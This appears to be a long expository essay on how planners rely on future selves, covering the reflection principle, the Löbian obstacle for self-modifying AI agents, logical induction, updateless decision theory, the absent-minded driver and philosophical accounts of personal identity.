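Once a person has started a plan, a stable ranking of outcomes will often keep her on course, because the steps she has already taken give her more reason to finish. An intention makes more difference before she has done anything that favours one plan over another. Suppose the farmer has two equally good sites. Even if her ranking stayed the same all week, her daughter couldn't tell from it which site to clear. If the farmer decides on the eastern site, her daughter can start there, and once the ground is clear, that site will also rank higher.

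The ranking could include some of this if she valued carrying out her decisions. An agent with Bratman's concern for self-governance would be much like that. But she would still need a record of what she decided, since the outcomes don't contain it, and she would have to avoid recalculating the ranking every time she was tempted.

A record of a decision may not be enough to carry it forward either. *Memory and Commitment to Do* discusses a Mr Shelby, who depends on notes from a past self whose motives he can't check. A note telling him to do something gives him only a reason to consider doing it, so he has to deliberate again each time he reads one. Someone who remembers the commitment itself can start on the next step.

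## Trusting a future self that knows more

Mr Shelby has to rely on a past self who knew more than he does, but planners more often have to rely on a future self who will know more than they do now. On Monday the farmer leaves the choice of lining for her shaft open, because by Friday she will have seen the soil at the bottom.

Suppose brick suits clay, stone suits sand, and she thinks the two soils equally likely. A suitable lining is worth 10 to her and an unsuitable one 4. If she picks a material on Monday, the lining is worth 7 on average. If she waits until Friday, it is worth 4 + 6r on average, where r is the chance that she will then choose the suitable material. Waiting is better whenever r is above 0.5, and when r is 0.9 it is worth 9.4. She can therefore decide on Monday to wait without knowing which material she will use, as long as she has some idea of how well she will choose.

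In this small case she could also write down a policy, brick for clay and stone for sand. But with ten things she might find and three responses to each, she would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies to compare. Demski and Garrabrant find it strange to expect the earlier self to search the much larger space of policies, since the earlier self is the smaller of the two selves. It is usually easier to leave part of the plan blank.

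Kokotajlo and Kumar, in *P₂B* (a recursive abbreviation of "Plan to P₂B Better"), treat leaving decisions to a better-informed future self as the normal way to plan. A planner that can't see an obvious sequence of actions leading to its goal can pass the problem on, usually to its own future self, after doing something that leaves that self better placed to solve it. In their example, someone looks up from her phone while walking through a building. She doesn't yet know where the door handle is, but she will a moment later, and she can then decide when and where to reach for it. On their view, gathering money or tools also serves to leave the future self better placed, though one commenter objected that planning could just as well be a way of getting more out of one's resources.

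Demski and Garrabrant, following Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals intelligently without being able to predict what it will do. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Standard decision theory cannot model this kind of trust, because it assumes an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. If such an agent knows its later choices will be the best ones, it can work out today what they will be.

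### Adopting a later self's opinion

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how a person's present beliefs should relate to her future ones. He called it the reflection principle:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

Supposing that she will later give A a probability of x, she should give it a probability of x now. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the ones she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

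The farmer, for example, thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her water is fit to drink. A laboratory test will leave her either 90 per cent sure or 30 per cent sure. Her beliefs are consistent only if she gives the better result a two-thirds chance, since 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. She can expect the test to change her confidence, but not to raise or lower it on average. If she already knew that the test would leave her 90 per cent sure, she could skip it and be 90 per cent sure today. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* compares this with a stock market, where traders who foresee tomorrow's price buy or sell until today's price matches it.

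Spohn points out that the principle doesn't depend on probabilities. In 1968, Robert Binkley had proposed a version for plain belief, under which anyone who believes she will believe something tomorrow should believe it now.

The principle fails when the person expects her judgement to get worse. Suppose the farmer is going to a wedding and knows that by midnight, after a good deal of wine, she will be 95 per cent sure that she can drive home safely. That is no reason to be 95 per cent sure of it at noon, and she should give someone else her keys. The principle also fails when she expects to forget. Commenters on the essay about credences gave the example of someone who knows her long new password today but will have forgotten it by next week, when she will give the right string of characters almost no probability. They also described a patient with a tumour who knows that if she is alive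 next year, she will think it was probably harmless. She can't take comfort from that now, because the average of her future credences leaves out the futures in which she has died.

So the farmer should defer to her later self only if that self will have all the evidence she has now and more, and will have reasoned from it in a way she now accepts. One commenter asked how to define the changes of mind that a person should accept in advance, and another suggested accepting only Bayesian updates. That rule is safe, but it leaves out the changes of mind that come from thinking longer about evidence a person already has.

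A plan needs more than agreement about the facts, since a well-informed later self may want something else. But even when the goals stay the same, it is hard to explain why an agent should trust reasoning it hasn't done yet.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Researchers first studied this problem with agents that act only on proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an early example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial.

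A formal proof system has axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a program can check any proof. Suppose an agent uses a system called T, and takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. One possible action is to start a successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. The successor might be a new machine or the same agent tomorrow. An agent that can approve successors built like itself is called a tiling agent, because its design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

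To start the successor, the agent needs a proof that doing so is safe. By reading the successor's program, it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe. It then has to get from "T proves the action safe" to "the action is safe". If the agent had the successor's proof, it could check it. But the successor hasn't found its proofs yet, and if the agent could find them all itself, there would be little point in having a successor. The agent therefore needs the general statement that whatever T proves is true.

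The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can't supply this. Löb's theorem applies to any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can prove P itself. So the system can prove that its own proof of P would guarantee P's truth only when it can already prove P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which arithmetic makes possible. Let P be any statement at all, for example "1 = 2", and suppose T accepts that if P is provable, P is true. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P". T can now reason as follows:

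1. Suppose L is provable. Then T can also prove *that* L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and the fact that L is provable together yield P, so P is provable too.
2. If P is provable, P is true, by the assumption. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. But that is exactly the sentence L, so T has now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by line 2, P is true.

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and its future self will do the same. To trust its future self's proofs without seeing them, the agent would need a proof in T that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T could prove this for every statement, it could also prove every statement, including that 1 = 2 and that every action is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An outside mathematician may have excellent reasons to believe whatever T proves, but an agent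 whose only reasons are proofs in T can't use them.

The agent could still approve a *weaker* successor. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true. An agent using T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, an agent using T+2 can approve one that uses T+1, and so on. But an agent that starts at T+10 can have at most ten generations of successors. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because the first successor must use a lower level, and any descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps.

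Each generation can also prove less than the last. For example, in one game a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always eventually beats a monster of any particular height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. A system that also assumes that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true can prove it for all heights.

### What the remedies cost

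Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 in a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, along with some partial remedies.

One of them replaces the descending series with an endless chain, in which system T0 trusts T1, T1 trusts T2, and no system trusts itself. The simplest version fails because T0 can turn each of its own proofs into a proof in T1 by adding one to the number of every system mentioned, so by trusting T1 it ends up trusting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by having system number n trust the next only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger system, such as standard set theory. T0 can check this condition for any particular n but can't prove it for every n, so it can't raise all the numbers at once.

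An agent can now approve an equally strong successor, but it has to believe that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory. Every system in the chain can prove this claim, though mathematicians have no reason to think it is true. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that some such flaw is unavoidable. If every system in an endless chain proves the next one sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard" models, so each system, even if consistent, proves something false of the ordinary whole numbers.

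The other main remedy, parametric polymorphism, introduces an unknown number k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. An outside observer can show that k could be arbitrarily large, but the agent never learns its value, so it can't rule out that its trust in its successor is about to end. It is also unclear what k would represent in the agent's model of the world.

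A programmer could avoid all this by building in a rule that the agent may start any successor that acts only on proofs in T, much as programmers built follow-through into STRIPS. The agent would let its successor run without ever concluding that the successor was safe, and it could never approve one with a better logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's post about this research, would similarly prefer to assume that the top level of an AI's learning algorithm stays fixed and ask how much the levels below can safely learn.

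Two more recent proposals require less than blanket approval. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that a program may modify itself if each modification comes with its own proof. The program can check each proof as it arrives, but a planner can't check next year's proofs today. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that no system can fully certify its successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period.

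### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its later selves too readily has a different problem. In one thought experiment, there is a new agent, or a new self of the same agent, on each day of an endless series. They all want somebody to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each presses the button unless it can prove that a later self will.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed eventually, whether by its present self or a later one. On the first day, it reasons that tomorrow's self will either press the button or leave it because it has proved that a later self will press it. Today's self trusts that proof, so it concludes that a later self will press the button in either case, and it leaves the button alone. Each later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, although each is sure that another will.

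The same thing can happen with probabilities. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives each agent access to the imaginary oracle that Wyeth and colleagues used for their self-predicting agents. An agent has to press unless it is certain that a later one will. If there were some doubt on day five about whether anyone would press from then on, there would be at least as much doubt about day six onwards. The fifth agent would then have to press, which would remove the doubt. Every agent must therefore be certain that the button will get pressed, but nothing in the set-up determines who presses it, and the oracle's answers can be consistent even if nobody does. Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a related logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It avoids the Löbian obstacle but fails this test too.

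The Bellman equation from earlier shows where the reasoning goes wrong. If the result is worth 1 and v is the value of having the button still unpressed, then

v = max(1, v),

where the 1 is for pressing now and the v inside the bracket is for waiting. The solution v = 1 makes the two options equally good, so an agent that waits each day is doing the best it can by its own reckoning, and it gets nothing. Suppose instead that each day's delay reduces the value by a tenth. The equation becomes v = max(1, 0.9v), which again gives v = 1, but waiting is now worth only 0.9 and the agent presses at once. These agents aren't procrastinating because of present bias, since pressing is no harder today than it will be tomorrow.

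One commenter on the oracle post found it hard to take the paradox seriously because it needs an infinite future. If the agents know there is a last day, the agent on that day will press the button. The reply was that a person can see immediately that somebody has to press the button, even with an infinite future, so a theory of good reasoning that misses this is incomplete. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but a planner with deadlines has little reason to worry about the paradox.

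Kokotajlo and Kumar consider whether their planner could keep improving its position forever and never use it. They answer that it should act directly whenever there is an obvious way to reach the goal, and that realistic planners can look out for such chances while they prepare. But they also expect that agents who pursue things like money as means for long enough will come to want them for their own sake. One researcher who commented on their essay said that when he is stuck, he reads textbooks and leaves the problem to his future self. This is a good plan only if he eventually returns to the problem.

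Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between the two problems. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning produces will be inconsistent. One that does so for no reason can be consistent, but it may put things off forever.

### Self-trust in a system that is still thinking

A more promising approach is to let the agent trust its later reasoning without being certain of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes. For example, before it has worked out the trillionth digit of pi, it can give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10 per cent. It can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

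A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, and each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Roughly, a system qualifies as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor's present prices repeatedly failed to reflect what its later prices would reveal, a trader could exploit the pattern.

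A logical inductor can't satisfy van Fraassen's principle exactly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same system, explains why with a version of the liar paradox. Let A be the sentence "Tomorrow the inductor will give A a probability below one half". Suppose the inductor learns today that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5001. That makes A false, so the inductor should give A a probability of zero today, but the principle requires 0.5001. The earlier self does better only because it knows exactly what probability the later one will give, not because the later one has been drinking or has forgotten something.

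Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the present self see its later probability only approximately. The self-trust result is

E_now[A × w] ≳ p × E_now[w].

E_now is the inductor's expected value today, and A is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w is 0 if the later probability is below p and 1 if it is clearly above p, and it rises gradually in between. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor keeps running". For example, the inductor's current probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be above 90 per cent, is already at least about 90 per cent.

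The self-trust result is stronger than having the right average. A system might give a statement an even chance today and expect to be either 90 or 10 per cent sure of it tomorrow, with equal probability. The average would be correct even if the system thought it would be 90 per cent sure when the statement was false and 10 per cent sure when it was true, which the self-trust result rules out.

This result gives a planner less than she might want, though. The error shrinks only in the long run, so the result guarantees nothing about any particular day, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It covers only later stages of the same algorithm running as designed, not a self that has been damaged or replaced by a different design. It is also only about beliefs. A logical inductor has no goals and makes no choices, so its trust in its later beliefs alone doesn't show that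 an agent should leave a decision to its later self.

### Leaving the later self alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an earlier self as trusting a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later self when given the chance. This definition depends on which modifications are possible. In 2013, Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust themselves.

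An agent may have reason to modify a later self that has the same goal and has learned only true things. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying just loses 10 dollars, and most agents would refuse. The earlier self trusts the later one about how the coin landed, so van Fraassen's principle holds, but it would still like to bind the later one to pay.

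Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so the agent pays the 10 dollars. Demski and colleagues prove results for two versions of the theory.

In the first version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later choice of its own.

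In the second version, the agent chooses each response when it needs it. This lets it leave decisions for later, but its earlier and later selves can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If g is the chance that the other press is green, pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g). An agent that puts g below one third will press red, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. Such an agent would want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues first prove their theorem by assuming that cases like this never arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

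Their main theorem comes closer to Vingean reflection. The agent knows that it will choose by its usual rule but doesn't know what it will choose. Each modification can change only one later response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to do at least as well as the best option it could fix now. For the farmer's lining, this means that 4 + 6r must be at least 7. If she thought she was likely to choose badly on Friday, she would do better to settle on brick on Monday. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this nearly defeats the purpose.

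*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens it. If the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself alone. For an agent that learns from experience, the average shortfall over all its decisions so far tends to zero, although it can still make individual mistakes. The proof also requires either that the agent's choices in different situations be related in a suitable way or that the agent keep exploring, which was dangerous for the agent that might sink instead of swim.

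Updateless agents have another difficulty if they reason like logical inductors. They act on commitments that their earliest self would have made, but a logical inductor's earliest self has done almost no reasoning. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the coin game in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and the predictor shows the agent some trial tosses. If the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the payment depends on what the agent would do on average over all the trial results it might have seen, it should ignore the evidence and pay.

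They would like an agent to give the same treatment to conclusions it reaches by thinking, but they don't yet have a rule for this. An agent that watches a coin land has a definite observation to respond to, but it is much less clear what an agent has observed when it has only thought for longer.

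## Which links between present and future self a plan needs

The farmer who digs a well on Monday and lines the shaft on Friday is the same person on both days, with the same body, the same goal, a memory of deciding to have a well, and perhaps a note on the kitchen wall. Monday's decisions also affect Friday's actions. These links nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them the plan depends on. One way to find out is to remove each link in turn, keep the others, and see whether the later steps are still likely to follow.

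Having the same body is the link a plan can most easily do without. Suppose a robot following a STRIPS plan crosses a room to a box, and then its motor fails. An engineer can put an identical robot in the same spot and load the rest of the plan into it, and the new robot will push the box. Some researchers treat a program running on many machines as a single agent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends content on many people's phones but can't share information between them during the day. In its model, the system is one agent with imperfect recall, because what it knows on one phone isn't available on the others.

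A body matters to most plans because it preserves the other links, such as memory and desire. The farmer's body preserves her memories and her wish for water from Monday until Friday, and she needs its hands to lay the stones.

### Forgetting the decision

Suppose she wakes on Friday with no memory of deciding anything about a well. She still wants water and still knows how to lay stone. Forgetting how to lay stone would be worse. *Agency and time* (Ferrero, 2022) lists, among the requirements for acting over time, enough memory that we don't have to relearn at every moment who we are and what we can do. She sees a deep hole with a heap of stone beside it. Because the digging is done, she can now get the water with less work than the whole job required on Monday, so she will probably line the shaft, just as an agent that replans at every step would.

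She therefore doesn't need to remember deciding on the plan if she can see how far it has got, or if she has a note such as "shaft dug, line it next". She is in difficulty if she has neither the memory nor a note, and different stages of the plan either look alike or require choices that match each other.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a footballer with the second problem. She chooses a side for her penalty before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can shoot properly only if the two choices match. If she always picks left, they will match, but a goalkeeper who knows her habit will save every shot. If she picks at random each time, her choices will differ on half her penalties, and a keeper who guesses will stop half of the rest, so she will score a quarter of the time. If she could toss a coin once and remember the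 result for both choices, she would score half the time.

### The absent-minded driver

The best-known case of a plan without memory comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in the bar, but he isn't allowed to use any device to keep count.

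He would like to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, but he can't follow that plan because he has to apply the same rule at both. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the value of his rule is

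4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each junction gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3. With this rule, the driver gets home on two nights in nine, reaches the motel on four in nine and ends up in the disastrous area on three in nine.

Isbell proved in 1957 that an agent with no opponent gains from this kind of randomising only if it can face the same decision twice on one path without knowing it. A driver who could remember passing the first junction would go home every night and get 4, so a reliable way of counting junctions could raise the forgetful driver's expected payoff by up to 2⅔.

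The record would not have to contain much. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a battlefield officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire. Similarly, someone might read a long report in the morning and by the afternoon remember only her conclusion. That is enough if she will act on the conclusion without the reasons, which Mr Shelby would not do.

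### Changing the plan at the junction

The driver seems to have a reason to change his mind once he is on the road. Suppose first that he can't randomise and has decided always to continue. When he sees a junction, it is as likely to be the second as the first, so exiting looks worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. The plan now looks wrong, even though he knew in the bar that he would see a junction and he still wants the same things. But if this reasoning leads him to exit, it would have led him to exit at the first junction. He must therefore be at the first junction now, so he should continue. If he always continues, though, he could be at either junction, and exiting looks better again.

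Randomising doesn't remove the problem. With p at 2/3, he reaches the second junction twice for every three times he reaches the first, so the chance that he is now at the first is 3/5. Suppose he uses this figure to value a new rule, which he would apply here and at any junction still to come. At the second junction the rule would be worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, so on average it is worth

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

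| Chance of continuing | Value worked out in the bar | Value worked out at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

By this reasoning, he should cut his chance of continuing to 1/3, but a driver who always followed that rule would average a payoff of only 1 per trip.

The extra value arises because the calculation at the junction changes what the driver does at the first junction but keeps the visits to the second that his original rule produced. In 300 trips under the original rule, he reaches the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times. The calculation assigns the new rule an average of 3 on each of those 200 visits. But a driver who followed the new rule, continuing only a third of the time, would reach the second junction on only 100 trips.

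It also counts twice every trip that passes both junctions, so even the original rule looks better on the road than in the bar. According to Grove and Halpern, two of the critics whom Piccione and Rubinstein answer, the driver in the bar would consider 4/3 a fair price for calling off the trip, but he would refuse it once he saw a junction.

If he changed his rule, he would also have to change his estimate of where he is. The only rule he would still accept after reconsidering in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. He would lose about a tenth of the original value by reconsidering, even though he made no mistake about the road.

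### Who controls the other junction

Piccione and Rubinstein regard the case as a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is to keep to a good plan unless one learns something new or comes to want something else. The other is to do whatever is best at each moment, given one's beliefs. Many replies reject the second calculation's assumption that the driver at one junction can choose for both.

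Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but they deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view the driver controls only the junction he is at. If he takes it as given that he continues two thirds of the time at the other one, then

exiting now = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continuing now = 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

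The driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. This method is better at confirming a good plan than at finding one, because it would also approve of pressing red both times in the red and green buttons example. Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets off. Piccione and Rubinstein also ask why he should treat a change of mind as a single event, when he will be in the same position at the next junction.

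In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) proposes rewriting the problem so that nobody meets the same decision twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents, equally likely to come first, and each takes the other's rule as given. If both use the same rule, they continue two thirds of the time. But one could always exit while the other always continues. The agent who continues would come first half the time, as the best outcome requires, and they would average 2, which is more than the single driver can get. The rewriting therefore seems to change the problem, because two agents can follow different rules and one agent without a memory can't.

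Other replies concern the figure of 3/5. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the paradox to one answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In that puzzle, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking. "Thirders" think she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, because a third of such wakings follow heads. "Halfers" think she should still say one half, because she already knew she would wake.

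The driver gets 3/5 by counting visits, as a thirder does. A halfer divides the probability of each whole trip evenly among the junctions on that trip. With p at 2/3, a third of trips include one junction and the rest include two, so the chance that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If he treats a new rule as applying at both junctions and adjusts his beliefs to fit it, its value on the road is 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar.

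Tewolde and colleagues describe two combinations of belief and decision theory under which the driver has no reason to abandon the best plan at the junction. A thirder should use causal decision theory and consider only what exiting here would cause. A halfer should use evidential decision theory and treat exiting here as a sign that he exits at the other junction too.

Mixing the two can lose money. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a coin toss sends a driver down a road with one junction or a road with two, and he can't tell the junctions apart. At each junction, somebody offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the road with one junction and loses him $1 otherwise. A halfer who considers each bet by itself thinks he has an even chance of winning, so he accepts. Half the time he wins $1.10, and the other half he accepts twice and loses $2, an average loss of 45 cents.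 He would refuse if he noticed that accepting one bet means accepting them all.

The driver is better off for having planned, even though he can't remember carrying out the first step. He remains linked to his earlier self because at each junction he either remembers his rule or can work it out again from the same facts, and he still wants to go home.

### Different goals and separate decisions

A plan needs the later self to be willing to take the next step, but she can have her own reasons for taking it and can disagree with the earlier self about nearly everything else. Suppose the farmer has lost interest in water by the time the pump is due, and fitting it costs her 2. She will still fit it if a neighbour who wants to share the well has promised her 3 for doing so.

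Shared goals are still the easiest way to get agreement between present and future selves. Without them, the planner has to foresee what her later self will want and arrange payments, fines or physical restraints accordingly. Ferrero summarises a model that Chrisoula Andreou discusses, in which a person is a series of momentary agents who may not identify with one another or benefit equally from what they do together. Such a series could complete a well, with one agent digging in the rain and another drinking the water, but every step would need its own motive.

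The present decision doesn't have to influence the later one either. The LCDT agent dug a shaft while treating its chance of buying a pump as fixed. Similarly, if the farmer's daughter has already ordered a pump for reasons of her own, the shaft is worth digging even though digging changes nobody's decision.

Decisions can also match without one influencing the other. The driver's action at the first junction determines whether he reaches the second, but not which rule he uses there. The article *absentminded driver* explains that his two choices match simply because his memory is poor, without anyone predicting what he will do.

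Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this idea to cases that do involve a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or with an extra 1,000 dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the agent would take the box alone. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it gives that possibility a probability of one half, taking the box alone is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars more than taking both. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might treat anything certain to act as it does like a copy of itself, even if no simulation exists. Such an agent would also plan for choices that are not made by its own body or in its future.

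### Being the same person

Philosophers can remove this last link by itself only in imaginary cases. In one that Derek Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories, character and intentions. Suppose this happens to the farmer on Wednesday. The two people can't both be her, since she was one person, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. But on Friday both remember deciding to line the shaft and both arrive with trowels, so the follow-through probability is, if anything, higher than before.

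In the opposite, more familiar case, a severe head injury might leave the farmer with no memory of the farm and no interest in wells. If a person is a living human body, she is still the same person, but the shaft will stay unlined. Being the same person is therefore neither necessary nor enough for the plan to succeed.

Parfit drew a similar conclusion about survival. He argued that psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity, are what matter when people care about their own future. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories, lasting desires and intentions that the person later carries out. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens with time. A woman of 70 may have few direct links with herself at 20, although an unbroken chain joins them. Parfit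 thought a person could reasonably care less about a future self to whom she was less connected, and that harming that self through great imprudence might be wrong in the way that harming somebody else is.

A plan depends on the few links between present and future self that bear on its next step, so the total amount of connectedness is at best a rough guide to whether the planner will carry it out. The farmer could change her religion, her friends and her taste in music by Friday and still line the shaft, but she might not line it if she lost only her interest in the well. Over several decades, however, the links a plan needs are likely to weaken along with the others.

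Brian Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He holds that the requirements of rationality concern only what a person is like at a single moment, and that her own past and future attitudes have no more authority over her than other people's do. One of his reasons comes from cases like the divided farmer. If what someone ought to believe or do depended on which earlier person she was, she would have to settle a dispute in metaphysics before she could work out what to believe or do.

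On this view, Monday's decision matters on Friday only as evidence and through what it has changed, such as the stone in the yard. If the farmer drops the plan because she now wants something else, she has wasted her work, but she may have been rational on both days. Two people can similarly make sensible choices separately that leave both worse off. Hedden's view fits the follow-through formula well, since the formula requires Monday's planner to predict Friday's choice. It is less convincing about a person who starts a new well every Monday and drops it every Friday. If her beliefs and wishes make sense on each day, Hedden can't find any further fault in the pattern, while Bratman would say she fails to govern her life over time.

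Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She agrees that no deep fact about a self holds a person together, but argues that the need to act does. At one moment, the farmer may want both to dig and to sleep. She has only one body, so she has to choose between them, and in choosing she takes herself to be someone over and above the two desires. The same need extends over time, because almost everything worth choosing takes a while. Someone who decides to pursue a career, keep up a friendship or dig a well chooses to be the person who will carry it on, so she already has to think of that later person as herself.

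Korsgaard also thinks Parfit's account leaves out a person's part in making the connections between her earlier and later selves. If the farmer argues herself out of a belief, the change is her own doing and need not divide her from her earlier self. If a surgeon produced the same change, it would not be her doing and might divide her from that self.

Her argument explains why people who plan think of themselves as lasting agents, but it shows less about whether the later person will cooperate. The farmer may have to think of the person who does the stonework on Friday as herself to choose the project as her own, but she can still be wrong about what that person will do. Not all planning requires thinking of the later person as oneself, since the farmer can plan a well whose pump her daughter will fit.

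### A standpoint that both selves share

Ferrero starts from the idea that a person can accept or reject a practical standpoint, such as an intention, only in the present. The mere passage of time therefore allows her to become alienated from a standpoint she used to have. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because someone can change completely through many small steps.

On Friday, the farmer might tell herself that she should stick to the plan because it is *hers*. Ferrero thinks this reasoning fails on either reading of "hers". If she means that she is continuous with Monday's farmer, it doesn't follow that she should still want what that farmer wanted. If she means that the two form a single integrated agent, she is assuming what she has to decide, because they form one only if she accepts the shared standpoint now. Her earlier self can invite her to accept it but can't do so for her.

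Ferrero says that people normally identify by default with the self of an hour ago or an hour ahead. They rarely notice this until a conversion, a crisis or a very distant plan exposes it. He imagines people who live one day at a time in a stable environment, repeating the same tasks. If someone asks one of them to save for a retirement decades away, she may decide to treat the old woman who will spend the money as herself, or to deal with her as a separate party. Ferrero doesn't think reason forces her to choose the first.

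Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman is an example of the second choice. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit large estates in several years and means to give them to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to, and asks her to think of the man who begs as somebody else. His plan may well succeed, but only because it no longer depends on his later self to give the land away.

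Ferrero changes the story so that the nobleman's politics drift slowly over many years. In middle age he still accepts some of his youthful ideals and expects to keep some of his present ones when he is old, but in old age he has nothing in common politically with his young self. A long plan could also change gradually, with the man at each stage willing to continue most of what he inherited, and end in something that his young self would have opposed.

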